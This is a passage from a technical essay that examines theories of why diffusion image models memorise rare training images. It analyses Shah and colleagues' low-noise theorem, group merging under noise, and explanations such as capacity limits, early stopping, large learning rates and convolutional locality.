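For a clean image x, the loss can be the usual squared error, averaged over the added noise z:

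L(h, x) = E‖h(√(1−σ²)·x + σz) − x‖²

The theorem allows any loss in place of this one. Theorem 4.2, with a fuller version in the appendix as Theorem A.1, splits the expected loss on new images into a part from points that the training set missed and a part from singletons. Leaving out subpopulations that appear more than once, whose contribution cannot be negative, gives

expected loss ≥ U + τ₁ · Σ L(h, x), summed over the singletons x

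where U is the part from unseen points and τ₁ is the same expected frequency as in Feldman's theorem.

The proof closely follows Feldman's. The expected loss is a sum over possible images of each image's probability times the denoiser's loss on it. The probability depends on the unknown frequencies, but the loss does not once the training set is fixed, because the algorithm uses only that set. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages. For a singleton, the average frequency is τ₁.

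The earlier example with 10,000 training examples had about 6,840 singletons and a τ₁ of 0.27/n. If the average loss on those singletons is higher than necessary by ε, the expected loss rises by 6,840 × 0.27/10,000 × ε, or about 0.18ε. For Zipf frequencies over 50,000 items, with 50,000 training examples, the increase is about 0.08ε. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, the increase can be as low as 0.0001ε, so ignoring singletons barely raises the denoiser's expected loss.

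### Why the noise has to be low

A denoiser receives only noisy versions of a singleton. Feldman's reasoning treats the singleton as one item, so it applies only if these versions stay close to one another and separate from the noisy versions of other images. Lemma A.4 in the appendix establishes the first part of this condition, that noisy versions of a singleton stay close to one another at low noise.

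The lemma depends on the length of the noise vector. A list of d independent random numbers with variance 1 has a length close to √d, and the chance that it exceeds 2√d is at most e^(−d/2). Almost every noisy copy therefore lies within 2σ√d of the shrunken original. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072, so two noisy copies of it are typically σ√(2d), or about 78σ, apart. If the pixel values also have variance 1, two unrelated pictures are typically about 78 apart before shrinking. At σ = 0.05, copies of the same picture are about 4 apart, while the shrunken originals of unrelated pictures are still about 78 apart. At σ = 0.95, the copies are about 74 apart and the shrunken originals only about 24.

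Shah and colleagues conclude that, at low noise levels, a denoiser that fits its singletons poorly has a higher expected denoising loss than it could have. This holds when a substantial share of the data belongs to subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n and the noise is too weak to blur those subpopulations together.

Three more steps are needed to get from this result to the claim that a good model must copy rare images, and each step has a gap. The criticisms below come from comparing the proof with Feldman's and from small calculations, not from a published critique, though later papers fill some of the gaps.

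### Does fitting one image help with its relatives?

The proof sums the loss over individual images and assigns each image its own probability, which works for a list of items that recur exactly but not for photographs. An equation in the appendix weights the loss on x by M_{i_x}(x), the probability of the exact image x within its subpopulation. This weight would be 1 if each subpopulation contained only one possible image, but for photographs it is close to zero, so the penalty for misfitting singletons is also close to zero.

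Feldman closed the same gap for classifiers with the coupling assumption, to which the proof by Shah and colleagues has no counterpart.

Noise might seem to supply the coupling by itself, because a noisy version of one picture could equally be a noisy version of its relative. For two images x and x′, the overlap between their clouds of noisy versions is

overlap = 2Φ(−√(1−σ²)·‖x − x′‖ / 2σ)

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. An overlap of 1 means that the clouds are identical, and 0 means that they are completely separate. Take two similar CIFAR-sized pictures whose values typically differ by 0.1, a tenth of the usual spread, so that the distance between them is about 5.5. At σ = 0.95 the overlap is 36%. At σ = 0.5 it is about two in a million, and at σ = 0.05 it is zero for all practical purposes. So noise couples related images only when it is heavy, which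 is where Shah and colleagues say that fitting singletons stops mattering. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* likewise describes noisy training images as covering too little of the space around unseen images when the noise is small.

A denoiser with a list of exceptions, like Feldman's modified classifier, could therefore return a grey square for every lightly noised singleton and still perfectly restore other images similar to the singletons.

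An explicit coupling assumption would rule out such a denoiser. Suppose that the average loss on new members of a singleton's subpopulation is at least λ times the loss on the singleton itself, for some λ between 0 and 1. The same proof then gives

expected loss ≥ U + λ · τ₁ · Σ L(h, x)

where U now covers the subpopulations missing from the training set. The assumption is plausible for neural networks, which do not normally treat isolated inputs as exceptions, and Feldman and Zhang found such a link in image classifiers. For denoisers, λ would have to be measured at the low noise levels where the argument applies.

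Even with coupling, the inequality penalises a high loss on singletons but does not make a loss of zero desirable. For example, a subpopulation's "images" might be single numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The training set contains one of them, x₁, and the noise level is σ = 0.1. Three denoisers have the following losses, averaged over the possible values of x₁.

| Denoiser | Loss on x₁ | Loss on a new member |
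|---|---|---|
| Always returns x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| Multiplies the noisy number by √(1−σ²), the best possible rule | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Divides the noisy number by √(1−σ²) | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |

For a singleton x₁ far from all other training images, the empirical optimum always returns x₁. It fits the singleton perfectly but does far worse than the other rules on new members of the subpopulation. A good denoiser needs to fit x₁ about as well as the best possible rule does, and any closer fit is useless or harmful. In Feldman's problem, fitting the singleton does not conflict with doing well on new members, because all members of a subpopulation share a label.

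### Could the model have fitted the image without seeing it?

The last denoiser in the table uses no training data. It undoes the shrinking and leaves the noise in place. Its loss is σ²/(1−σ²) per pixel value, which is 0.0025 at σ = 0.05, compared with 1 for always guessing the average picture. It fits every picture about equally well, including pictures outside the training set. A trained network should do better still, but a low loss at low noise is weak evidence that the network has memorised anything.

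Shah and colleagues nevertheless treat a near-zero loss on a singleton as evidence of memorisation, and omit Feldman's comparison with a model trained without that example.

Van den Burg and Williams had already applied this comparison to generators in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021). They scored each training example by how much its log-probability under the model rose when it was included in the training set. They tested the score on variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that compresses and reconstructs images, and noted that it applies equally to diffusion models. To avoid retraining for every example, they left out a batch at a time and averaged over repeated runs.

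On CIFAR-10 their scores ran from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. A score of 97 means that training on a picture multiplied its probability density by e⁹⁷, which is a factor of only about 1.03 for each of its 3,072 pixel values. They also found that highly memorised pictures were not necessarily outliers.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, make the comparison with the denoising loss itself, which is closer to what the theorem needs. Write R for the average reduction in loss on x that comes from adding x to the training set:

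loss on x after training with it = loss on x after training without it − R

If a model trained without x would have a high loss on x, then fitting x well requires a large R, so fitting x implies memorising it. The argument therefore also needs to assume that a model cannot learn to denoise a rare image from the rest of the training set.

This assumption is doubtful at low noise. Removing a little noise from a photograph of a rare bird mostly means restoring edges and textures, which many other photographs also contain. As with label memorisation, the average of R is essentially the difference between the loss on unseen images and the loss on training images. *Two Calm Ends* reports that this difference occurs mainly at intermediate noise levels for a network trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though the network's finished samples are mostly copies. Because this is an average, a few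 singletons could still have a large R at low noise. The assumption is more plausible at noise levels that hide the details that distinguish a rare group but leave the group recognisable.

### From one noise level to a finished picture

The theorem concerns a single denoising step, whereas a copy is produced by many steps. Shah and colleagues say that no analysis yet follows the process through to the generated images.

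A denoiser can fit a training point at low noise and still almost never generate it. One example has a training set of two numbers, −1 and +1, and a denoiser that equals the empirical optimum at noise levels of 0.3 and below but always returns +1 at higher levels. This denoiser fits both training points at σ = 0.3, but the high-noise steps of sampling push nearly every sample towards +1. A run that starts from the random number z reaches 0.954 + 0.3z when the noise level has fallen to 0.3. The run ends at −1 only if this value is negative, which requires z to be below −3.18 and happens in about 0.07% of runs.

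Real networks behave similarly. *Two Calm Ends* compares a network that copied training images in 92.2% of its samples with one that copied in none. Replacing the first network's denoiser with the second's at noise levels below 0.14 reduced its copying only to 91.0%, and the reverse swap left the second network at 0%.

To repair the gap, one needs a link between the denoising loss at all noise levels and the probability of generating x. Sule and colleagues provide one. Let m be the average increase in the log-probability of generating x when x is added to the training set, and let R now be the reduction in loss summed over all noise levels with a particular weighting. Then

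R − G_without ≤ m ≤ R + G_with

The two G terms, for models trained without x and with it, measure an inconsistency within each model. At every noise level, the partly denoised images produced during sampling follow a distribution that has a true score. G is the weighted squared difference between this true score and the score the network has learnt, so it would be zero for a perfectly consistent model. If both terms are small, m is close to R, so an image that the model has memorised, as measured by loss, also becomes more likely as an output.

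A lower loss could therefore imply that copies are more likely to be generated if the reduction remains large when summed over noise levels and the inconsistencies are small. Neither condition follows from a good fit at one noise level. Even a large m would not show that copies are common, because m measures only how probability changes relative to its original value. An increase of 10 in natural log-probability makes an output about 22,000 times as likely, but an output that started at one in a trillion would still appear only about once in 45 million samples.

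Sule and colleagues' training runs also show that the loss on new images is a poor guide to copying. They trained models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures and checked 10,000 samples from each for copies. By about a million training steps, all the samples were copies for every training set except the largest. The loss on held-out pictures kept falling throughout. The quantity that the theorem bounds, averaged here over noise levels, can therefore improve while a model comes to produce only copies, though this does not establish that copying caused the improvement.

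Sule and colleagues prove a further upper bound on how much training on x can change the loss on x. Its leading terms depend on the distance from x to its nearest neighbour in the training set and on how sharply the loss curves around x in a model trained without it. The bound fits the intuition that isolated images leave more room for memorisation, but proving that memorisation is necessary would require a lower bound. In their experiments on photographs of faces, average curvature rose as copying increased, but the curvature at an individual picture did not predict how often the model copied it.

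## Why added noise is said to remove the need

Shah and colleagues argue that fitting rare images no longer helps when the noise is heavy. Noise hides the features that distinguish one subpopulation from another. Once a denoiser cannot distinguish a rare kind of bird from a common one, Shah and colleagues treat the two as a single group and add their frequencies. With enough noise, few training images are singletons, meaning the only ones from their group, and τ₁, the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation, becomes small. In this section, "memorising" means fitting, and the need to memorise is the extra expected loss of a denoiser that does not fit its singletons.

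If added noise removes the need to memorise, fitting individual training images at high noise has no benefit. Ordinary training can still produce models that do this. Shah and colleagues show one, trained on a small dataset, that returns sharp pictures from very noisy inputs, whereas a model trained on much more data returns a blur from the same inputs.

### Measuring how far two groups have merged

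Shah and colleagues measure merging with the total variation distance, or TV, which also appears in Feldman's coupling assumption. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, give two equivalent formulas for it:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

Here A can be any set of outcomes, and p and q are the densities of the two distributions P and Q. The set with the largest difference contains every outcome that is more probable under P than under Q. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If a coin toss decides which of two groups a noisy image comes from, an observer's best guess about the group is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 50% when TV is 0 and 100% when it is 1. Adding noise can never increase TV.

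Shah and colleagues call two groups ε-merged if their TV is at most a small tolerance ε, and ε-separated if it is more than 2ε. They work with Gaussian groups, which are round, bell-shaped clouds with variance 1 in every direction. Noising multiplies the distance between the centres by √(1−σ²). The variance stays at 1, because the shrunken variance 1−σ² and the noise variance σ² add up to 1. The clouds therefore keep their size while their centres move together. Lemma 4.4 gives two thresholds for a pair whose original TV is C:

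ε-separated if σ ≤ √(1 − (2ε/C)²)

ε-merged if σ ≥ √(1 − (ε/C)²)

Both formulas follow if TV shrinks in proportion to the distance between the centres, from C to C·√(1−σ²). Between the thresholds, the pair counts as neither merged nor separated.

### The lemmas cover only groups that already coincide

Lemma 4.4 in the main text applies to any constant C, but the detailed versions in the appendix, Lemmas A.5 and A.6, cover only C = 1/600. Their proof works only for pairs with a TV of at most 1/600. At a TV of 1/600, the best guess about which group a clean image came from is right 50.08% of the time. If ε is a tenth of C, this pair counts as separated under the lemmas up to σ ≈ 0.980 and as merged from σ ≈ 0.995, but "separated" then means only that TV is above 1/3,000.

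The restriction comes from a theorem in *Polynomial Time and Private Learning of Unbounded Gaussian Mixture Models* (Arbas, Ashtiani and Liaw, 2023). If the TV between two Gaussians is below 1/600, it lies between Δ/200 and Δ/√2, where Δ, for two round groups with variance 1, is the distance between their centres. For small Δ, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the sharper value Δ/√(2π), or about 0.4Δ. The centres of a pair with a TV of 1/600 are therefore only about 0.004 standard deviations apart.

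The constants 1/200 and 1/√2 are also too loose to give the thresholds in the lemmas. For the pair above, the upper bound guarantees merging only when σ is at least about 0.998, and the lower bound does not guarantee separation at any noise level.

A more serious problem is that the lemmas and the main theorem concern different kinds of groups. The theorem assumes groups that do not overlap. A remark in the appendix extends it to Gaussian groups that barely overlap because their centres are far apart (TV close to 1). So the proof of merging does not apply to any of the groups for which Shah and colleagues derive a need to memorise.

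### How much noise it takes to merge distant groups

For two round Gaussians of the same size, Devroye and colleagues quote an exact formula. Suppose the centres are Δ apart and each coordinate has standard deviation s. After noising,

TV = 2Φ(r/2) − 1, with r = √(1−σ²)·Δ / √((1−σ²)·s² + σ²)

where Φ(a) is again the share of a standard bell curve below a. The quantity r is the distance between the noisy centres, measured in standard deviations of the noisy groups. For Δ = 10 and s = 1, the formula gives the following values.

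| Noise level σ | TV | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | almost always |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 76% |
| 0.999 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 0.9999 | 0.06 | 53% |

TV falls to 0.05 only at about σ = 0.9999. This is much more noise than σ = 0.9, because on the unshrunken scale, where noise can grow without limit, 0.9 corresponds to about 2 and 0.9999 to about 71. To bring TV down to 0.05, the noise on that scale must be about eight times the distance between the centres, so groups twice as far apart need twice as much noise.

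The formula also shows that only half of Lemma 4.4 holds for distant groups. As the centres move together, TV falls by a smaller proportion than the distance between them, so a pair stays separated at least as long as the lemma predicts but merges later than it predicts. For well-separated groups and ε = 0.05, the lemma's merging threshold is σ ≈ 0.9987. At that noise level, two groups whose centres were originally 10 apart still have a TV of 0.20, and groups 100 apart have a TV of 0.99.

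*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) supplies the missing proof that distant groups merge. For round Gaussians with variance 1 and centres at most w apart, it guarantees a TV of at most ε once √(1−σ²) is below ε/w. With ε = 0.05, this means noise of about 20 times the distance between the centres on the unshrunken scale. This bound is higher than the exact multiple of eight, but it grows with distance in the same way. The paper proves a similar result for non-Gaussian groups whose distributions would be similar if their centres coincided.

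Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, approach merging through the sampler. As in the earlier example with two training numbers and fresh noise at each step, a run begins to commit to one of two classes only when the noise has fallen far enough. They locate this change, which they call speciation, at

Λ·(1−σ²) = 1

where Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. For two equally common groups with Δ = 10 and s = 1, Λ is 5² + 1 = 26, so speciation happens at σ ≈ 0.98. TV at that level is still about 0.67. In simulations, Biroli and colleagues copied a run at the speciation level and let the two copies continue with different random noise. Both copies ended in the same class about 78% of the time. Speciation therefore begins when the groups are still fairly easy to tell apart, and it happens at much less noise than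 merging with a strict tolerance.

Biroli and colleagues also identify a lower noise level above which the noised training set has practically the same distribution as noised data from the true distribution. The empirical optimum is then close to the ideal denoiser, so fitting the training set and learning the true distribution no longer conflict. Their criterion compares the entropy of the true noisy distribution with that of n clouds that do not overlap. For data from a single round Gaussian with variance 1 in d dimensions, it gives σ = n^(−1/d). With 50,000 examples, that is 0.58 in 20 dimensions but 0.996 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, so the true level should be lower. However, agreement across the whole dataset does not rule out a conflict for singletons, because each rare group contributes little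 to the total.

### Groups within groups

Some subpopulations of images are closer together than others. Two species of warbler, for example, resemble each other much more than either resembles a truck. Li and Chen prove that when Gaussian groups form a tree of clusters within clusters, rising noise merges the closest groups first. One of their examples has four groups of numbers, each with variance 1, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. For a tolerance of 0.1, their formula guarantees that each neighbouring pair has merged by the time the noise reaches about 2,000 on the unshrunken scale, and that all four groups have merged by about 300,000.

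They found a similar order in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars, added noise for up to 490 of the model's 500 steps, and had the model remove it. They then used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, to check which features had survived. The colour changed mainly when they had added between 450 and 470 steps of noise. The background mostly survived until step 480, and the share of pictures that kept it then fell by 25% within ten steps. Cars that differ only in colour therefore merge at lower noise than cars in different surroundings. This was a preliminary experiment with a single prompt, but its result agrees with the theory.

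Classes of images can also share the same average image and differ in other ways. *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure* (Achilli, Benedetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes their criterion in terms of free entropy, roughly the log-probability of a noisy image under each class. Two classes merge when the average gap between their free entropies is no larger than its random fluctuations. The criterion also predicts that nested classes merge one after another.

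Natural images may have clusters at every scale instead of a few distinct levels. In *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes*, Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues (2026) study a mathematical model of such data, a random landscape with valleys inside valleys. Using the exact score and methods from statistical physics, they find that the clusters merge over a range of noise levels rather than at a single one. This range can span orders of magnitude when the landscape is very rugged. The ratio between its highest and lowest noise variance grows as the ruggedness to the power 2/H − 1, where H, between 0 and 1, describes how the landscape varies with distance. At H = ½, doubling the ruggedness makes the ratio eight times as large.

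### Merging can make τ₁ larger

Shah and colleagues infer that merging makes τ₁ small, citing Feldman's lemma that τ₁ is tiny when the frequencies have a gap around 1/n. But merging does not generally create such a gap. It adds frequencies together, so it can move groups that were too rare to matter into the range near 1/n, where misfitting a singleton raises the error substantially.

The following idealised calculation, which does not come from a published paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose every group has the same frequency c/n, so that each has c training examples on average. The formula for τ₁ then reduces to c/n. Merging groups increases c, so τ₁ rises and the number of singletons, about n·e^(−c), falls. If a denoiser's loss on every singleton is one unit higher than necessary, its expected loss rises by τ₁ times the number of singletons, or about c·e^(−c). The figures for n =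 10,000 are as follows.

| Average examples per group, c | Number of groups | Singletons | τ₁ | Total cost, c·e^(−c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 0.01/n | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 9,050 | 0.1/n | 0.09 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,680 | 1/n | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10/n | 0.0005 |

If noise merges the million smallest groups a hundred at a time, the total penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.37. Merging the resulting groups ten at a time then reduces it almost to zero. This penalty equals the chance that a new image comes from a group with exactly one training example. That chance is highest for groups of intermediate size, because a new image almost always comes from a group the model has never seen when groups are tiny, and from one with many examples when they are large.

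The cost does not always rise first. Under the Zipf frequencies from Feldman's example, the total cost starts at about 0.08. If noise merges these groups ten at a time, each with the groups nearest to it in frequency, the number of singletons drops from about 8,500 to 1,200, while τ₁ rises from 0.47/n to about 1.5/n. The total cost falls to about 0.04. In both examples τ₁ rises, whereas Shah and colleagues describe it as falling, and the cost eventually disappears because hardly any singletons are left.

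Both calculations assume that groups merge completely and that misfitting a singleton adds the same loss at every noise level. The second assumption is unrealistic because heavy noise also limits how well even the best possible denoiser can perform.

### Why ignoring a rare group eventually costs nothing

The squared error gives a more direct reason to expect the need to vanish. Suppose that a rare group makes up a share w of the data and a common group makes up the rest. Both are round Gaussians with variance 1, and their centres are Δ apart. The best denoiser works out the probability that a noisy image came from each group and weights its estimate accordingly. Another denoiser ignores the rare group and treats every image as a member of the common one. Its extra loss, averaged over all images, is

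w · p̄ · σ⁴ · Δ²

where p̄ is the average probability that the best denoiser gives to the rare group when the image really comes from it. This formula follows from Bayes's rule and, like the calculations above, is not taken from the literature.

At extreme noise the image contains no information about its group, so p̄ falls to w and the extra loss is only about w²·Δ². For a group that makes up one image in 10,000, the extra loss is 10,000 times smaller than if the best denoiser could still recognise the group. Both the denoiser that ignores the group and the best possible denoiser have a large loss on the group's members.

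For a rare group, this happens well before TV nears zero. TV weights the two groups equally, whereas a good denoiser needs strong evidence before it assigns an image to a group with a frequency of one in 10,000. With Δ = 10, p̄ is above 0.99 at σ = 0.5, about 0.5 at σ = 0.9 and below 0.001 at σ = 0.99. At σ = 0.99, TV is still 0.52, but knowing about the rare group brings almost no benefit. If the centres are 100 apart instead of 10, p̄ falls to one half only at σ ≈ 0.999.

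The extra loss also becomes very small at low noise because of the factor σ⁴, which is 0.000006 at σ = 0.05. A denoiser can restore a lightly noised image even if it assigns the image to the wrong group. With Δ = 10 and w = 1/10,000, the extra loss is largest at about σ = 0.85.

Shah and colleagues are therefore right that the need to fit rare images vanishes when the noise is high enough, but not because τ₁ becomes small. The noise level required depends on how far a rare group is from the others and how rare it is compared with its neighbours. A rare warbler can become indistinguishable from common warblers at moderate noise, while an equally rare image that resembles nothing else in the dataset may remain worth fitting until the noise is much higher.

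## Why trained networks usually stop short of copying

Most trained networks generate new images, even though the empirical optimum has the lowest training loss. To explain this, researchers have proposed that networks are too small to store their training images, that training ends too soon or takes steps that are too large, and that the design of image networks hinders copying. Here "memorising" means copying unless otherwise stated.

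### How strongly the training loss favours copying

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, compare the empirical optimum with the ideal denoiser, which one could compute only from the true distribution of images. They measure errors in the score, and prove that the ideal denoiser's loss on the training images is higher by exactly

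gap = E‖∇log p̂_t(x_t) − ∇log p_t(x_t)‖²

Here p̂_t is the density of noisy training images, p_t is the density of noisy images from the true distribution, and E averages over noisy training images. The gap is zero only if the two scores are equal on those images.

For data in well-separated clusters, Ye and colleagues prove that the gap at low noise is at least proportional to d/σ², where d is the number of dimensions. This figure looks large because it measures error in the score, which magnifies small errors in the denoiser. Measured as the denoiser's squared error, the gap is about dσ². Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) calculate the same amount for round Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. At σ = 0.1, this is 0.01 for each number in the image, the same as the difference in the earlier bell-curve example between the best possible rule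 and the denoiser that always returned its training point.

Both calculations assume that the data vary independently in all d dimensions. Photographs do not, so the gap should be smaller for them. Adding data narrows the gap very slowly. According to Ye and colleagues, the distance between the training set and the true distribution shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving that distance in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many examples.

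### How large a network must be to copy

A network can copy its training images only if it can represent the empirical optimum. Ye and colleagues construct one network that approximates this optimum and another that approximates the true score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first has about n parameters and the second about ε^(−d/2β), where ε is the permitted error and β measures how smooth the data distribution is. They conclude that copying requires a network that grows with the training set, whereas learning the true distribution does not.

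The theorem does not prove that conclusion, because it gives network sizes that are sufficient but does not show that smaller networks would fail. For images, the formulas even seem to suggest that copying needs the smaller network. With ε = 0.1, β = 2 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the second formula, for the true score, gives 10⁷⁶⁸ parameters. The true score is easier to represent only if images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Copying plausibly still needs a large network, since a network that reproduces n unrelated images must store them somehow. In experiments on eight Gaussian clusters in 32 dimensions, larger networks copied more, and networks trained on more points copied less.

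Buchanan and colleagues analyse a simpler kind of model more exactly. Their data come from K round Gaussian clusters, and their model is the ideal denoiser for a mixture of M clusters. Training adjusts the centres and width of the model's clusters. With M = K, the model can match the true distribution. With M = N, the number of training examples, it can store every example as a cluster of zero width. With M between K and N, it can store only M of the examples.

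Storing only some of the examples is expensive. Whenever the model has to denoise an example that it did not store, it returns something else from the same cluster. For clusters with variance 1, the squared error is about 2d if it returns another member and about d if it returns an average of many members. The extra loss is therefore about C·d·(1 − M/N), with C between 1 and 2, while the extra loss of the true denoiser is only dσ². At a single noise level, the two are equal when

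M = N·(1 − σ²/C)

At low noise, a diffusion model gets a lower training loss by learning the true distribution than by memorising, unless it has room for nearly all N of its training examples.

Buchanan and colleagues then trained such models and looked for the size at which at least half of the generated samples were copies. Their full formula averages over noise levels, and they fitted the weights in this average to the results. The fitted formula placed the transition at M ≈ 0.8N and was accurate in settings they had left out of the fit. The 0.8 therefore comes from the experiments, but the theory correctly predicted that the transition would grow in proportion to N.

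In this model each stored example uses up one cluster. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its images, so its capacity is harder to count. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured it on ImageNet in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They used U-Nets, a common design that processes an image at several resolutions, with 6.7 to 83 million parameters and training sets of 10 to 100,000 pictures. For each combination of network size and training-set size, they trained four networks on independent training sets and estimated how much information a generated picture carries about which network made it. The estimate is high when each network copies its own training set and low when all four have learnt the same distribution.

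Pai and colleagues calculated a critical training-set size for each network from how its results changed as the training set grew. At a quarter of that size, about half of the generated pictures were copies, and just above that size, none were. The critical size grew roughly in proportion to the network's width. A formula fitted to the smaller networks correctly predicted that the largest one would not copy when trained on 250,000 pictures, and predicted the FID to within 15%.

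However, limited capacity cannot explain every case. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained networks with about 500 million parameters on at most 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures, which contain only about 50 million numbers. These networks had ample room to store their training sets, yet they generated new pictures for a long stretch of training before they began to copy.

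### Good pictures come early and copies come late

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize*, measured when image quality peaked and when copying began. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 pictures and counted copies with the one-third test. FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, or around 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs.

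Early stopping means ending training between these two times, when the pictures are good and still new. The interval grows with the training set. If the same rate held for a million photographs, copying would begin only after 300 million steps. With fewer than about 330 photographs, it would begin before the pictures became good. Doubling the network's width halved both the training needed to make good pictures and the training before copying began.

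Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in their much larger networks. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 100% of the output for their smaller training sets and 1% for the largest. When they stopped the run on 16,384 images at the onset of copying, the model had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. They saw the same scaling in Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a small set of web images and in a diffusion model that generates text.

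They also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated pictures from the same noise with each. Until copying began, the two networks produced nearly identical pictures. The networks must have learnt something about faces in general, because they had no training photographs in common. Afterwards, each network's pictures became more like the photographs in its own training set.

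The delay has a mathematical explanation in simplified networks, where the target function splits into components that gradient descent learns at different speeds. If a component has rate λ, the error that remains in it after training time τ is proportional to e^(−λτ). Favero and colleagues split the score of the noisy training set into the true score and a correction around each training image, which pulls nearby points towards that image. The rates for the true score barely depend on n. Each correction matters only for the noisy versions of one image. These make up 1/n of the training data, so the rate for the correction contains a factor of 1/n. Learning the corrections therefore takes a time of at least the order of

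τ_mem ~ n/σ^ν

The exponent ν depends on the network and is 1 or 2 for the standard simplified ones. Lower noise makes the corrections sharper and slower to learn.

This derivation assumes noise so low that the clouds around different training images do not overlap. It also assumes kernel regression, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. Favero and colleagues observed the same scaling in small networks that also learn their features.

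Bonnaire and colleagues independently derive a similar result for networks with a random, frozen first layer, in the limit where the numbers of images (n), features and dimensions (d) all grow together. At a given noise level, copying takes about n/d times as long as learning the true distribution. Once n exceeds the number of random features, the network cannot represent the empirical optimum, and it does not copy however long it is trained. The calculation builds on *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, in which George, Veiga and Macris worked out the training and test errors of such networks and found that copying also depends on how many noisy versions of each image are used in training.

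When data are scarce, a network stopped early enough to avoid copying can fail to learn all the rules its data follow. Favero and colleagues show this with an artificial grammar that generates strings of symbols through L levels of rules. With v symbols and m ways to expand each one, a network needs about v·m^(L+1) training strings to learn all the rules, or 4,096 for v = 16, m = 4 and L = 3. A network trained on 16,384 strings learnt to produce mostly valid new strings before it began to copy, whereas one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying. In a harder grammar with five levels, 1,024 training strings were enough to learn the lower-level rules, but the output followed the highest-level rules only once it consisted of copies.

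### Steps too large to settle on the empirical optimum

*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose the loss near a minimum is λθ²/2, where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. If ηλ is greater than 2, every step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it. Training can therefore settle only in minima whose curvature is at most 2/η.

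At low noise the empirical optimum lies in a very narrow valley, because it is a very steep function. In the example with training points at −1 and +1, the slope of the optimal denoiser at zero is √(1−σ²)/σ², which is about 11 at σ = 0.3 and about 400 at σ = 0.05. Wu and colleagues study one-dimensional data and a network with a single hidden layer. They prove that training cannot settle arbitrarily close to the empirical optimum if σ is small enough and

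η > 4096·σ² / (√(1−σ²)·n²·Δ)

where Δ is the smallest gap between training points.

The proof applies only at extremely low noise, because it requires σ to be less than about an eighth of Δ. Twenty points scattered at random over an interval of length 1 typically have a smallest gap of around 1/400, so σ would have to be below about 0.0003. The theorem also does not establish whether a network that stays some distance from the empirical optimum could still copy.

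Wu and colleagues trained a network on ten points in two dimensions. With a learning rate of 0.05, it generated samples close to those points, while with a learning rate of 2, its samples followed a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training data. This worked well because the true distribution was also bell-shaped. With more complicated data, the same tendency would produce samples that are new but less faithful to the true distribution, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that a larger learning rate improves the samples.

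### Networks that see only part of the image

The explanations so far could apply to almost any network. Kamb and Ganguli, in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2025), proposed one that depends on how image networks work. Convolutional networks estimate each pixel mainly from the pixels around it. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, extend this idea. In their local models, each pixel sees only a patch of the noisy image and computes

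estimate for a pixel = Σᵢ wᵢ(patch) × (value of that pixel in training image i)

This is the formula for the empirical optimum, except that the weights depend on the patch instead of the whole image. The weight can fall mostly on different training images for different pixels, so the finished picture can be new. Kamb and Ganguli found that such models predict the individual pictures generated by small convolutional networks, with a median r² of about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

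Hunt and colleagues use "memorise" in a narrower sense, for a pixel that puts nearly all its weight on a single training image. They show that this happens when

I > ln n

where I is the mutual information between what the pixel sees and the clean image, in natural units. For 50,000 training images, ln n is about 10.8. If the pixel sees twice as much information, avoiding memorisation takes the square of the original number of images, or 2.5 billion. Less noise raises I, and a smaller patch lowers it. Both the local models and networks early in training stay near the boundary by relying on smaller patches as the noise falls.

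The local models also predicted individual pictures generated by U-Nets and by transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image, with a median r² of roughly 0.85 to 0.93. The agreement was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined. Locality therefore describes what these networks learn first, but not everything they learn later. The boundary also concerns an average over images, so a patch from a very unusual picture could reveal its source even when a typical patch does not.

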